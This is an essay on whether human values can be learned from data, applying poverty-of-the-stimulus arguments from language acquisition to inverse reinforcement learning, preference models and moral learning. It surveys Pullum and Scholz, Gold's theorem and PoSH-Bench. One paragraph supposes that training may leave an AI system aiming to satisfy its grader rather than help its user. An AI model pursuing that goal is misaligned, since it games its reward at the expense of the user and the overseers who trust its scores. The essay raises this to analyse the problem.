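# Can human values be learned from data? Poverty of the stimulus arguments applied to value learning

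## The argument and what it would mean for values

A poverty of the stimulus argument holds that a learner must have supplied part of what they know, because the evidence they had was too poor to explain all of it. Pullum and Scholz (2002), in *Empirical assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, trace the name to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who used it in 1980 while explaining how children acquire grammar. Psychologists and philosophers have since applied the same reasoning to many other abilities. Human values are a natural candidate, and lately a practical one, because researchers in artificial intelligence hope that machines can learn them from people's actions, stated preferences and writing. If that evidence is too poor, the remedy depends on the way in which it is poor.

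### The general form

Writers on the subject seldom state the argument in full. Pullum and Scholz list thirteen separate claims that others had mixed together under the one name, among them that children learn fast, that nobody rewards them for it, and that the speech around them contains many slips. The core is simpler. Pearl (2021), in *Poverty of the Stimulus Without Tears*, sets it out in four steps, and Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, write the learner's options as a set of hypotheses. Put together, the argument runs as follows:

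1. **Target.** A learner has to arrive at one correct hypothesis, h₀, out of a set of candidates H = {h₀, h₁, …, hₙ}.
2. **Poverty.** The learner's input fits several members of H and does not single out h₀.
3. **Success.** Learners reliably settle on h₀ all the same.
4. **Prior.** Something other than the input must therefore steer them towards h₀.

That something is a prior, or inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner favour one hypothesis over another that fits the data equally well. A prior need not be innate, since, as Pearl points out, a child may have derived it from earlier experience. A full explanation must then cover how the child learned that prior, which may have required a still earlier one, and so on back to something innate.

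English yes/no questions are the standard illustration. "The man is tall" becomes "Is the man tall?" when the speaker moves the auxiliary verb "is" to the front. A child who has heard only short pairs like this one could have learned either "front the first auxiliary" or "front the auxiliary of the main clause", since both rules give the right result. The rules give different results for "The man who is tall is in the room". Fronting the first auxiliary produces "Is the man who tall is in the room?", which English speakers reject, while fronting the main clause's auxiliary produces "Is the man who is tall in the room?"

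*Empirical re-assessment of stimulus poverty arguments* (Legate and Yang, 2002) adds two more candidate rules. One fronts the last auxiliary, and the other fronts the auxiliary whose position in the sentence is a prime number. The short pair fits even the absurd-sounding second rule, because "is" is the third word in "The man is tall" and three is prime. A learner who relied on data alone would need evidence against every such rule.

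Chomsky argued that a child who chose the simplest rule that fits would choose the wrong one. Finding the first auxiliary requires only following the order of words, whereas finding the main one requires understanding how the sentence divides into clauses. Laurence and Margolis (2001), in *The Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, make it a separate premise that the correct principles need not be simpler or more natural than their rivals, and typically are not. Chomsky also held that a person may go through much of life without hearing a sentence that decides between the two rules. Linguists still dispute that claim, as well as whether a general-purpose learner would need such sentences.

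### Some prior, or a special one

The four steps show only that the learner has some prior, which nobody in the debate denies. A kitten in the same household hears the same sentences as the child but never learns to ask a question, so the child must have something the kitten lacks. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine, whom most accounts cast as Chomsky's empiricist opponent, wrote that even a behaviourist is "knowingly and cheerfully up to his neck in innate mechanisms", a remark that Laurence and Margolis quote with approval. Artificial learners have priors too. Hao (2025), in *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success*, notes that a neural network's mathematical structure limits the patterns it can capture and makes it favour some generalisations over others before it has processed any words.

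The parties disagree about the kind of prior involved. A domain-specific prior helps with learning one subject, such as grammar or morality, while a domain-general prior, such as a preference for simple patterns or a habit of tracking how often things occur together, helps with learning anything. *Innateness and Language*, Dupre's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, splits the argument into two steps. The first concludes that some innate factor is at work, because general learning mechanisms fail on the child's data. The second adds the premise that this factor is specific to language, which gives Chomsky's position. The psychologist Michael Tomasello accepts the first conclusion but rejects the added premise. On his account, children learn language with innate abilities for recognising patterns, reading other minds and cooperating, none of which is dedicated to language.

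The same gap exists for values. The claim that a learner of human values needs some prior is true but close to trivial. The further claim that it needs a strong prior specific to values, such as an inborn aversion to harming others or a built-in inventory of human concerns, is substantial and needs its own evidence. A prior's strength is also separate from its specificity. A learner could have a strong but entirely general preference for simple hypotheses, or a slight tendency to treat injuries as bad that applies only to morality. An argument that establishes the trivial claim does not support the substantial one until someone has shown that general priors fall short.

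### What the learner of values is trying to learn

People who apply the argument to values discuss two different learners. One is a child developing a morality. A parent's sentence "don't hit your sister" fits separate rules about sisters, people smaller than oneself, causing pain, and annoying parents. If children reliably arrive at one of these rules and ignore the rest, the four steps apply just as they do to grammar.

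The other learner is a machine meant to learn what people value, and for it the argument changes at step 3. Children do learn to form questions, so the task is to explain how. Researchers are still trying to get machines to learn values, and in many settings they cannot yet confirm that a machine has done so. The argument therefore gives a condition for success. If the data fit many accounts of what people value, whoever builds the machine must either supply a prior that favours the right account or find data that rule out the wrong ones. The machine must also learn whose values it is dealing with, because even two siblings may end up with quite different values, whereas children in one speech community end up with much the same grammar.

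What counts as a value also has to be clear. Gabriel (2020) writes in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that the word can be a placeholder for many things in discussions of AI. Three of its meanings matter most here.

The narrowest sense of "value" is preference. Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which a person's choices show, from stated preferences, which people report when asked. Machine learning researchers usually use preferences as a stand-in for values because they are easy to collect and to express as numbers. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that preferences are a poor stand-in because people construct them from reasons and more basic values, which a list of preferences leaves out.

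"Values" can also mean moral rules, such as a rule against breaking promises. People can break a rule they hold, and they can apply it to strangers whose affairs have no bearing on their own preferences. What people condemn and excuse therefore provides at least as much evidence of their moral rules as what they choose for themselves.

In the most demanding sense, a person's values are what they would endorse on reflection, with better information and clearer reasoning. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of someone who values smoking only because they falsely believe it does little harm. The smoker's choices are clear evidence of a preference for cigarettes, but much weaker evidence of what the smoker would want after learning the truth. For many questions, nobody has yet done the reflection that would provide any evidence.

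The question of what people ought to value goes beyond all three, and Gabriel treats it as a limit on value learning as a whole. No collection of facts about what people choose or believe can settle it, because people could be mistaken. It would remain open even if a machine learned every existing human attitude without error.

### The machinery of inference

Research on machine value learning uses terms from reinforcement learning, a method in which an artificial agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. A *reward function* is a rule that assigns a number to each situation or action, and researchers use it as a model of what an agent wants. A *policy* is a rule for what the agent does in each situation. A taxi driver's policy might be to take the ring road before nine and the high street afterwards, and the reward function behind it might assign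 weights to time, fuel and tolls.

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a good policy. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers the reward function from what the agent does. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines the task as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". A reward function is useful because it carries over to new circumstances. If the ring road closed, a machine that had merely copied a taxi driver's routes would have no basis for choosing a new one, but a machine that had inferred the driver's reward function could plan another route.

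That definition assumes that the driver acts optimally, which is usually false. Most researchers assume instead that people choose better options more often, but not always. The common version is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of choosing option *c* is proportional to exp(β·U(*c*)), where U(*c*) is the option's expected value to the person and β measures how reliably the person chooses well. Choices are random at β = 0 and approach perfection as β grows. With two options, a person picks the better one 90% of the time when β times the difference in value is about 2.2.

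A *preference model*, or reward model, applies much the same idea to comparisons. People mark which of two responses to the same request they prefer. The model assigns each response a score, and training adjusts the scores until the preferred responses tend to score higher. Chatbot developers then use the scores as the reward in further training. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains, these comparisons can reveal only differences between scores. Adding ten to every score would not change any prediction.

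### Knowing values and pursuing them

A learner can infer what someone wants without acting to bring it about. A fraudster, for example, may understand a widow's wishes better than her children do. This gap is wide for values but hardly shows in grammar, where a child who knows the rule for questions will normally use it when asking one. An argument about whether a learner can infer values therefore need not apply to whether it will act on them, or vice versa.

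Much of the work on value learning addresses only how an AI could infer human values. De Font-Reaulx, for example, assumes for the purposes of his paper that the AI already has the goal of maximising whatever values it has inferred, and asks how it could infer them well. That is a reasonable way to isolate a problem, but the assumption needs its own defence. Training can leave a system's goals underdetermined, just as behaviour can leave a person's values underdetermined. If a system earns reward whenever its answer both helps the user and satisfies the grader, the rewards fit both a goal of helping the user and a goal of satisfying the grader. The system might represent human values very accurately under either goal.

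### Three ways for evidence to fall short

Data can be insufficient in quite different ways, the most familiar being a plain shortage. De Font-Reaulx values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never found one there and so has never shown this by running away. Any record of a person's behaviour will leave out most of what that person cares about, and it cannot include responses to inventions and catastrophes that have yet to occur. More observation helps if the relevant situations arise, but otherwise the learner has to extrapolate. De Font-Reaulx argues that it often can, because people value many things as means to others. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin does not want a scorpion in the bedroom either, since a scorpion threatens health and most people value health. This extrapolation still relies on a prior that people's values are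 connected in this way.

When data are confounded, two possible causes always occur together, and more observations of the same kind cannot separate them. The learner needs a different kind of example, and a few may be enough. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a problem of this type in one of its test settings, Roadworld, where the values to be learned were correlated with one another. The child who has heard only short questions is in the same position. Pullum and Scholz reserve the name "poverty of the stimulus" for cases in which the deciding sentences exist in the language but are too rare for a child to count on hearing them.

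There are also questions that no amount of data of a given kind could answer. A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data of that kind would determine it, and *partly identifiable* if the data would narrow it to a known set of alternatives. The scores of a preference model are only partly identifiable from comparisons, but this is harmless because adding a constant to every score doesn't change any choice. Other identification failures are harmful. For example, when someone buys a lottery ticket, an observer may conclude that the buyer enjoys the gamble or has misjudged the odds. An observer who rules out error must conclude that the ticket is worth its price to the buyer, while one who allows for error has other possible explanations. *Training human models is an unsolved problem* argues that the more a model allows people to act against their values, the less their actions reveal about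 what those values are.

A case's type is not always obvious. De Font-Reaulx describes a shopper, Ben, who picks up a can of anchovies, either because he wants anchovies or because he wants tuna and thinks the can contains it. The purchase alone fits both explanations. But someone could watch how Ben reacts when he opens the can, so his data are merely confounded, as long as the observer can take his reaction at face value.

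Pearl treats errors in the data as a separate problem. A slip of the tongue may lead a child to reject the correct rule, and an uncharacteristic choice may lead an observer to reject the correct account of a person's values. Such errors are evidence for a wrong answer, whereas under poverty of the stimulus the evidence is not enough to single out one answer.

### A worked example

Suppose an observer wants to know whether Anna values kindness or politeness, and these are the only two possibilities. In every choice the observer has seen, the kind option was also the polite one. The observer thinks politeness is more likely, based on experience with other people, and starts with odds of 9 to 1 in its favor. Suppose also that people follow their value 90% of the time.

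The observer updates by multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed choice if Anna values kindness divided by its probability if she values politeness. When one option is both kind and polite and the other is neither, the two probabilities are equal and the ratio is 1, so even a hundred such choices leave the odds unchanged. Anna's lapses don't change the odds either, since a lapse has a probability of 10% whichever she values.

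Now Anna must choose between a kind but rude option and a polite but unkind one. For example, she could tell a friend an unwelcome truth in front of others to prevent a serious mistake, or she could smile and let it happen. She speaks up. The probability of that choice was 90% if she values kindness and 10% if she values politeness, so it favors kindness by a likelihood ratio of 9.

| What Anna does | Probability if she values kindness | Probability if she values politeness | Ratio | Odds afterwards |
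|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the kind and polite option, any number of times | 90% each time | 90% each time | 1 | 1 to 9 |
| Picks the kind but rude option | 90% | 10% | 9 | 1 to 1 |
| Picks the kind but rude option again | 90% | 10% | 9 | 9 to 1 |

Two well-chosen observations thus change the observer's conclusion, which no number of the earlier ones could do. The prior alone determines the conclusion while the data are confounded, but its influence shrinks quickly once they are not. An observer who started at odds of 1 to 729 would need three such choices to reach even odds and a fourth to reach 9 to 1. Only an observer who gave kindness a prior probability of zero would never change their mind.

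The assumption that people follow their values 90% of the time matters as much as the starting odds. If they did so only 60% of the time, each telling choice would multiply the odds by 1.5, and the original observer would need six such choices to raise the odds above even. At 50%, choices would provide no information about values.

Better-chosen situations cannot rule out hypotheses on which Anna chooses against her own values more than half the time. A third hypothesis is that she values *unkindness* but picks the wrong option by her own standards nine times out of ten. She would then take the kind option with 90% probability, just as she would if she valued kindness and nearly always succeeded. The two hypotheses give the same probabilities for every choice anyone could put in front of her, so observing her choices never changes their relative odds. Asking her might not help, because her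 answer is also behaviour, and someone who errs so consistently might err there too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that even a preference for simpler explanations does not rule out hypotheses of this sort. Almost anyone would dismiss this one at once, but because of a belief about how people go wrong, which the observer has to hold before looking at Anna's choices.

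## Corpus counts, proofs and trained networks in the language debate

Researchers have tested poverty of the stimulus arguments more thoroughly on grammar than on anything else. They have counted sentences in transcripts of adults talking to children, proved theorems about what a learner could do with unlimited examples, and trained neural networks on roughly as many words as a child hears. Some of their findings hold for learners of any kind, but others depend on the fact that competent speakers mostly agree on what is correct, and people often lack that agreement about values.

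### How rare the deciding sentences are

Chomsky claimed that a person might go through much of life without hearing a question that decides between the two fronting rules, but he offered no count. This was Pullum and Scholz's main complaint, and they quickly found such questions when they looked. The fifteenth question in an archive of *Wall Street Journal* text was one. They found others in an Oscar Wilde play, the script of a television comedy popular with children, and recordings of adults talking to a two-year-old called Nina. One of her carers asked, "Where's the little blue crib that was in the house before?" A speaker who fronted the first auxiliary would have said, "Where was the little blue crib that in the house before is?"

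Pullum and Scholz then estimated how many deciding questions a child might hear by the age of three. They used a study of 42 American families by the psychologists Betty Hart and Todd Risley, in which children in families on welfare heard the least speech, about 10 million words by that age. At four words per utterance, that is 2.5 million utterances. About 30% of parents' utterances were questions, which gives 750,000 questions. If at least 1% of these were deciding questions, as in the texts Pullum and Scholz had sampled, the child would have heard at least 7,500, and an estimate ten times too high would still leave 750. They challenged defenders of the argument to explain why 750 examples would be too few. They took no position on whether people have innate knowledge of language.

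Legate and Yang accepted that deciding questions exist but argued that there are too few of them. Pullum and Scholz had reported on one of Nina's recorded sessions, which contained more deciding questions than any other. Legate and Yang went through all 56 sessions and found 14 deciding questions among 46,499 adult sentences. In the recordings of a second child, Adam, they found 4 among 20,372. All 18 began with a word such as "where" or "what", whereas Chomsky's examples were yes/no questions.

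To judge whether so few deciding questions could be enough, Legate and Yang looked for another piece of grammar that children master at about the same age. English-speaking children stop leaving out subjects, as in "want juice", at around three. Many linguists think sentences such as "There is a train" teach them to include subjects, because "there" has no meaning and only fills the subject's place. Such sentences made up 1.2% of a sample of 11,214 adult sentences. Legate and Yang reasoned that if children learned the question rule from examples by the same age, the deciding questions should be about equally common. Their published rates, 0.068% for Nina and 0.045% for Adam, are shares of questions only. As a share of all sentences, the measure they used for the "there" sentences, Nina's rate is 0.03%, about forty times too low.

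The two sides' numbers are closer than the tone of the exchange suggests. At Nina's rate, the 2.5 million utterances in Pullum and Scholz's estimate would contain about 750 deciding questions, which matches their fallback figure. The two sides still disagree about how many examples a child needs. The only evidence on this in the exchange is Legate and Yang's comparison, which assumes that two quite different lessons take about the same number of examples.

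The comparison also depends on when children learn the question rule. Legate and Yang take the age from Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama's 1987 experiment, in which children aged between three years two months and five years eleven months were told to "Ask Jabba if the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy". No child made the mistake that the first-auxiliary rule predicts, "Is the boy who watching Mickey Mouse is happy?", and Legate and Yang conclude that even the youngest had the right rule. But Yang and colleagues report that in the same experiment, accuracy was 38% for children younger than about four years seven months and 80% for the older ones. The younger children got most of their questions wrong in other ways. If mastery comes nearer five than three, the comparison with grammatical subjects at age three is poor, and rarer evidence might be enough. Legate and Yang themselves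 note that children learn early what they often hear evidence for. French children, for example, place their verbs correctly at about eighteen months, and about 7% of the sentences they hear show the rule.

The absence of this mistake from children's speech still needs an explanation. A child who tried simple rules first should have fronted the first auxiliary at some point, and somebody should have heard it.

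The linguist Robert Freidin raised a further difficulty, which Pullum and Scholz set aside. Even after hearing thousands of deciding questions, a child could conclude that a speaker may front either auxiliary, not just the main clause's, because every correct question would fit that rule too. It would help if someone told the child that "Is the man who tall is in the room?" is wrong, but most researchers believe that children get little correction of this kind.

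### What positive examples cannot identify

E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that no learner can learn certain classes of languages without correction. Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, sets out the short proof with the following definitions. A language is a set of sentences. An environment is an endless sequence of sentences drawn only from the target language, in which each of its sentences appears at least once. A learner is any function that takes the sentences heard so far and returns a guess about which language they come from. The learner *identifies* a language if, in every environment for that language, its guesses eventually become and stay right. It identifies a class of languages if it identifies every member.

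Suppose a class of languages contains an infinite series L₁ ⊂ L₂ ⊂ L₃ ⊂ …, in which each language has all the sentences of the one before and some more. Suppose the class also contains L∞, the language made up of all the sentences in the series. Gold proved that no learner can identify such a class from positive examples.

For a miniature case, let L₁ contain "good" and "very good", let L₂ add "very very good", and so on, with L∞ allowing any number of "very"s. An opponent who chooses the order of the examples can beat any learner as follows:

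1. Present only phrases from L₁ until the learner settles on L₁. If it never does, it has failed to identify L₁.
2. Start presenting phrases from L₂ as well, until the learner settles on L₂. The earlier phrases all belong to L₂ too, so the sequence is still a fair one.
3. Carry on in the same way with L₃, L₄ and the rest.

A learner that keeps following the opponent never settles on a language, even though the phrases it hears make up a complete environment for L∞. If it stops at, say, L₅ while the opponent is presenting L₆, the opponent keeps presenting L₆ and the learner stays wrong. If it jumps to L∞, the opponent keeps presenting the same smaller language, and the learner is wrong again. Corrections would remove the problem, because the learner could guess L∞ until someone told it that a phrase had too many "very"s, and then lower its limit to fit.

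The theorem concerns the set of languages a learner must be able to identify, not the complexity of any one language. A learner that always guesses English identifies English, however complex English is. Johnson stresses that the theorem covers some learners that prefer simple hypotheses, some with limited memories, and some that take note of what they have not heard. It therefore applies to more than blank slates, contrary to what several critics had supposed. If a learner must be able to identify every candidate language in any environment, preferring some candidates to others is not enough. It needs fewer candidates or a less demanding test.

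Gold's test is harder than a child's task in two ways and easier in one. The learner must succeed in every environment, including ones arranged to mislead it, and must end up with exactly the right language, but it has unlimited time. With a deadline, it would fail the test on even a class of two overlapping languages, because an opponent could present only sentences that belong to both until time ran out. Children learn in ordinary households, need only come close to their parents' language, and do so in a few years. Johnson therefore separates "identifiable" from "acquirable" and shows that neither implies the other. He compares Gold's theorem to Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which limits every calculator but has never caused one to fail in ordinary use. Gold's model does not specify where a restriction on the candidate languages would come from, so the theorem does not show that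 such a restriction must be innate.

The most important of the three assumptions is the opponent. In *Unsupervised Language Acquisition*, Clark (2001) instead assumes that sentences come from an ergodic random process, roughly one whose long-run frequencies are stable and do not depend on where it started. Nearly all the classes of language that interest linguists are then identifiable with probability one, because the absence of a phrase is now evidence that the language forbids it. Suppose phrases with four or more "very"s would make up 1% of what people said if the language allowed them. The chance of hearing none in a thousand independent phrases would be about 1 in 23,000, so a learner who has heard none can fairly conclude that the language forbids them.

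Nick Chater and Paul Vitányi went further in 2007 and described a learner that can master any language a computer could generate, again from positive examples drawn at random. Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, point out that this learner would need calculations that no computer could complete. In their view, every known result this general requires an impossible amount of time or data, and learning within realistic limits always requires a restricted set of hypotheses. They take this as firm support for the poverty of the stimulus argument. It does support the conclusion that a learner needs some prior, but it doesn't settle whether that prior has to be about language.

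### A general learner that comes to prefer hierarchy

Amy Perfors, Joshua Tenenbaum and Terry Regier argued in *The learnability of abstract syntactic principles* (2011) that children need not be born knowing that grammar is hierarchical. Their model compares whole grammars, including flat ones, which treat a sentence as a string of words, and hierarchical ones, which build it out of phrases within phrases. It scores each grammar by Bayes's rule, multiplying a prior that favours shorter grammars by the probability the grammar assigns to the sentences heard. On ordinary speech to children, the hierarchical kind scores higher, even though the prior does not favour hierarchy as such.

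A small invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose there are five kinds of noun phrase, among them "the man", "the tall man" and "the man who is tall", and every sentence has one before the verb and one after it. A flat grammar lists each sentence pattern separately and needs 25 rules to cover them all. A hierarchical grammar needs six, one for how a sentence is put together and five for what can count as a noun phrase. Suppose also that each rule halves a grammar's prior probability, and that each grammar treats the patterns it allows as equally likely. After the learner has heard all 25 patterns, the two grammars fit the data equally well, but the hierarchical grammar's prior is 2¹⁹ (more than 500,000) times higher. If the learner has heard only three patterns, once each, the flat grammar does better, because it covers them with three rules and assigns no probability to patterns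 the learner has not heard.

The winning grammar also determines how questions are formed. In it, "the man who is tall" is a unit that can stand wherever "the man" can. A learner that has heard "Is the man in the room?" will therefore accept "Is the man who is tall in the room?" even if it has never heard a question like it. The evidence is indirect, since it comes from statements and short questions that seem irrelevant. Such evidence is easy to overlook when the argument is about which questions decide between two rules, and neither Legate and Yang's counts nor Pullum and Scholz's include it.

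A nativist can answer that the learner did not invent hierarchical grammars, because the modellers included them among its candidates. Kodner and colleagues say that narrowing the candidates in a similar proposal is itself an innate mechanism, much like those that defenders of the poverty argument propose. The reply has some force, but the ability to represent phrases within phrases is a much weaker endowment than an instruction to use them in grammar, and people may need that ability for other things, such as making plans with steps inside steps. The model also describes an ideal learner, so it shows that the information is available but not whether children find it this way.

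### Networks trained on a child's share of words

A language model learns to predict the next word in a text without being given a list of grammars, and large ones now almost always write grammatical English. Kodner and colleagues reply that this misses the point, because the puzzle was always how children learn so much from so little. Children hear at most about ten million words a year and speak largely grammatically at three, whereas OpenAI's GPT-3 trained on 300 billion words and word fragments, which would take a child some 30,000 years to hear. Kodner and colleagues add that even a network that learned language from as little data as a child would have biases of its own, so it would not be a blank slate.

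The amount of training data, at least, is easy to change. Since 2023, researchers in a series of competitions called the BabyLM Challenge have trained models on amounts of text closer to what people hear growing up. The most systematic test of poverty arguments at this scale is PoSH-Bench, which Yang and colleagues released in 2026. It combines training texts of 10, 30, 50 and 100 million words with a set of grammar tests. Estimates of what children hear by age five run from 6 to 60 million words, so the three smaller sizes cover most of that range. About three quarters of the text at those three sizes is transcribed speech, including speech to children, film subtitles and telephone calls. The rest is simple writing, such as children's stories.

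The tests cover four parts of English grammar that linguists have long used in poverty arguments:

- **Question formation.** "Will the man who did read the book leave?" is grammatical, and "Did the man who read the book will leave?" is not.
- **Islands**, which are parts of a sentence that a question word cannot come from. Nobody says "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?"
- **Binding**, which governs words like "herself". In "The boy said the girl likes herself", the word has to refer to the girl.
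- **Wanna.** English allows "When do you wanna laugh?" but not "Who do you wanna laugh?"

The test has 500 pairs of sentences for each of nine sentence types. Both sentences in a pair use common words, but only one is grammatical. A model gets a pair right if it rates the grammatical sentence as more predictable, so guessing would score 50%.

The researchers also made a version of the 10, 30 and 50 million word texts without direct evidence, deleting every sentence that a filter flagged as deciding evidence on questions or binding. In the full text, these were 0.22% of sentences for questions and 0.067% for binding. The first figure is well above Legate and Yang's rate, but the filter was designed to delete too much, and the texts are more varied than speech to toddlers. A check of 1,000 of the remaining candidate sentences found no deciding questions, and a similar check for binding found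 six examples.

Yang and colleagues trained transformers (the type of network behind current chatbots), LSTMs (an older type that reads one word at a time) and 5-gram models (which predict each word from the four before it). The transformers did best overall. For comparison, the last column gives the scores of GPT-2, a transformer that OpenAI trained on 40 gigabytes of mostly written text and released in 2019.

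| Accuracy (%) of transformers | 10M words, filtered | 30M, filtered | 50M, filtered | 100M, unfiltered | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question formation | 55.7 | 54.7 | 53.8 | 51.9 | 78.7 |
| Binding | 52.8 | 57.6 | 65.1 | 73.1 | 77.5 |
| Islands | 68.2 | 72.0 | 72.2 | 81.5 | 95.1 |
| Wanna | 77.7 | 70.1 | 84.9 | 92.1 | 43.6 |

Every score in the three filtered columns is above chance by a statistical test. Yang and colleagues conclude that a network with no built-in grammar can learn something about each of the four from as little as ten million words, without direct evidence. The scores support this for islands and wanna, but the support is weaker for question formation, the standard example in the debate. With 1,500 pairs per run, a score of 54% can be reliably above chance and still be of no use to a speaker, and the score did not improve with more text. Most of the small advantage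 came from questions like the one above, where the man does the reading. When someone else acts on him, as in "Will the man who the boy did see leave?", the transformers scored between 48% and 55%.

The 5-gram models offer a further reason for doubt. They cannot represent clauses, yet on the filtered texts they scored between 57% and 61% on question formation, slightly better than the transformers. A model can therefore score a few points above chance on these pairs without representing how sentences divide into clauses.

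Putting the deciding sentences back made no consistent difference. On question formation, the transformers scored 55.0% with them and 55.7% without them at 10 million words, and 54.1% and 53.8% at 50 million. Legate and Yang had disagreed with Pullum and Scholz over whether children hear enough of these sentences, but both sides had treated them as necessary for a learner without innate grammar. The experiment cannot settle whether they were right, because models that fail with or without the sentences do not show how the sentences would affect a model able to use them. The source of the text seems to have mattered more. Yang and colleagues write that child-style text gave better results on question formation than the same amount of Wikipedia text, but their averages show the reverse for both types of network at every size. Transformers trained on Wikipedia scored 59% to 61%. Wikipedia's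 sentences are about three times as long as those in the child-style text, and may show more of how clauses fit together.

Children improve faster than the transformers did. In earlier studies that Yang and colleagues collect, children's accuracy on binding rose from 57.5% at around four to 89.4% at around six. The transformers were still at 73.1% after 100 million words, more than most six-year-olds have heard. They scored 91% on pairs like the boy-and-girl example above, but only 55% on sentences such as "The boy said the girl's dad likes himself". The comparison is rough because the children had to act out or produce sentences, while the models only ranked pairs.

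If general learning from as much language as a child hears falls short, adding the right bias might close the gap. The researchers tried three biases, each on transformers trained on 10 million words. For the first, they trained the network on strings of nested brackets before training it on language, to prepare it for structures inside structures. The second steered the network's attention towards words close together in a sentence's grammatical tree, which was supplied by a separate parsing program. The third imitated a young child's short memory by making the network concentrate on recent words at first and relaxing the limit as training went on. On three broad tests of English grammar, the tree bias helped most and the memory limit came second. On PoSH-Bench the differences were smaller and less consistent. The tree bias helped with questions and binding but not with islands, while brackets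 and limited memory together helped with islands. No bias closed the gap on everything tested, but the researchers implemented each in only one way, and a different version might have done better.

How far the networks succeed also depends on the test. Yang and colleagues cite a 2025 study that used stricter tests on models trained on 10 to 100 million words. Those models failed to learn two kinds of island, the same two on which the PoSH-Bench transformers scored between 74% and 94%. Hao objects to such tests altogether. Linguists who make poverty arguments ask whether a speaker judges a sentence to be well formed, whereas a language model only assigns one sentence a higher probability than another, which it can do without rejecting the wrong rule. Moreover, a learner that forms questions by moving words can make the mistake of fronting the wrong auxiliary. A language model doesn't move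 words, so Hao would expect it to assign the correct question a higher probability by default and would give it no credit for doing so. However, models trained on about as much language as a child experiences barely showed this default.

Both sides can therefore find support in PoSH-Bench. Empiricists can point to islands and *wanna*, and nativists to question formation and the speed of children's progress. The networks' failures are weaker evidence for innate grammar than they may look, because the networks had only text, while children hear sentences in situations that help to show what they mean. Yang and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which training on meaning helped transformers to learn hierarchical rules. Newer work continues in both directions. *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences* (August 2026) argues that the way to settle the debate is to find a learner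 with no language-specific bias that still comes to favour the patterns people favour, and it presents language models as such a learner for word order.

The difficulty mostly disappears with enough text and computing power. Yang and colleagues gave the same pairs to GPT-5.4, a far larger OpenAI model, and asked it directly which sentence in each pair was grammatical. It scored between 92% and 100% on each of the nine kinds of pair.

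### What carries over to values

The objection that networks are trained on far more language than children encounter matters for explaining how children learn language, but there is no reason to limit a machine meant to learn human values to the amount of data a child gets. GPT-5.4's scores suggest that a shortage of examples was the main obstacle to learning grammar, and that more text removed it. More text would also solve the problem for values where examples are too few, but it would not help a model distinguish kindness from politeness if the two always occurred together in the data.

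The scores mean something only because people agree on the answers. Yang and colleagues wrote 4,500 pairs of sentences and marked one sentence in each as correct, and hardly any English speaker would object to their choices. For decades linguists had built a poverty of the stimulus argument on the word "one", as in "John has a blue glass but Alice doesn't have one". Pullum and Scholz doubted that a rule children were supposed to have learned was a rule of English. When Yang and colleagues ran a pilot study, native speakers judged the sentences inconsistently, so the researchers left "one" out of the benchmark. A test of values built on the same principle would include the wrongness of torturing for fun but leave out abortion, eating meat and how much to give to strangers. A machine could get full marks without anyone learning how it handles the questions people argue about. The disagreements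 may also reflect real differences in people's values, in which case there is no single set of answers to mark against.

Even when people agree, their agreement also settles less about morality than about grammar. If every speaker of a dialect accepts a sentence, it is grammatical in that dialect, but a society can agree that slavery is acceptable and be wrong. A benchmark of shared moral judgments would therefore measure only whether a machine has learned what people believe.

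Gold's theorem applies only partly to value learning, because children are corrected a good deal for their conduct but little for their grammar. A parent who says "don't hit your sister" supplies the kind of negative example that Gold's learner lacks. A machine that only watches what people do is closer to Gold's learner, but in one respect its task is harder. Every sentence Gold's learner receives belongs to the target language, whereas many of people's choices go against their own values, and the machine would have to work out which ones.

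The reply from random sampling is also weaker for values. In language, a speaker who could have used a construction but never did gives evidence against it. But people often fail to show a value because the occasion never came up. A learner that treated every gap in the record as evidence would conclude, for example, that de Font-Reaulx does not mind scorpions in his bedroom. An observer needs to know which choices a person had before drawing conclusions from such a gap.

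Indirect evidence carries over better to value learning. A learner that knows what a noun phrase is can handle a question it has never heard, and one that knows people value health can predict how a stranger will feel about scorpions. In both cases the learner reuses a part it has learned elsewhere. How much this helps depends on how many human values are built from shared parts. Some plainly are, but an observer may learn very little about a person's other values from their taste in music.

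Pullum and Scholz noticed that if the sentences that distinguish the right rule from the wrong one are as rare as Chomsky claimed, some adults may have learned the wrong rule without anyone finding out. This would hardly matter for grammar, since someone who fronts the wrong auxiliary once in a lifetime will still be understood. But a machine could similarly agree with the people it learned from on every choice that has arisen so far and still differ from them over whether to keep a dying patient on a ventilator, and nobody would know until that choice arose.

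## Experiments on how people learn moral rules

Some philosophers and psychologists have argued that children acquire morality much as Chomsky said they acquire grammar. Their main evidence comes from dilemmas about runaway trolleys, in which people's judgments follow a distinction that few can state and apparently nobody taught them. The philosopher Shaun Nichols answers that a child could learn such distinctions from a few examples by ordinary statistical reasoning. He and his colleagues have tested the idea by teaching people made-up rules.

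### The moral version of the argument

Children everywhere come to judge actions as permissible, obligatory or forbidden. Dwyer (2008) argues in *Mind Your Morals* that they do so whether or not adults give them much moral instruction. She therefore takes seriously the idea of a universal moral grammar, an inborn set of constraints on the moralities a child can acquire. A child would acquire one of the permitted moralities by growing up in a particular place, much as they acquire English or Mandarin. Dwyer applies the poverty argument mainly to the capacity to make moral judgments at all, and she accepts that family and culture influence what a child considers wrong.

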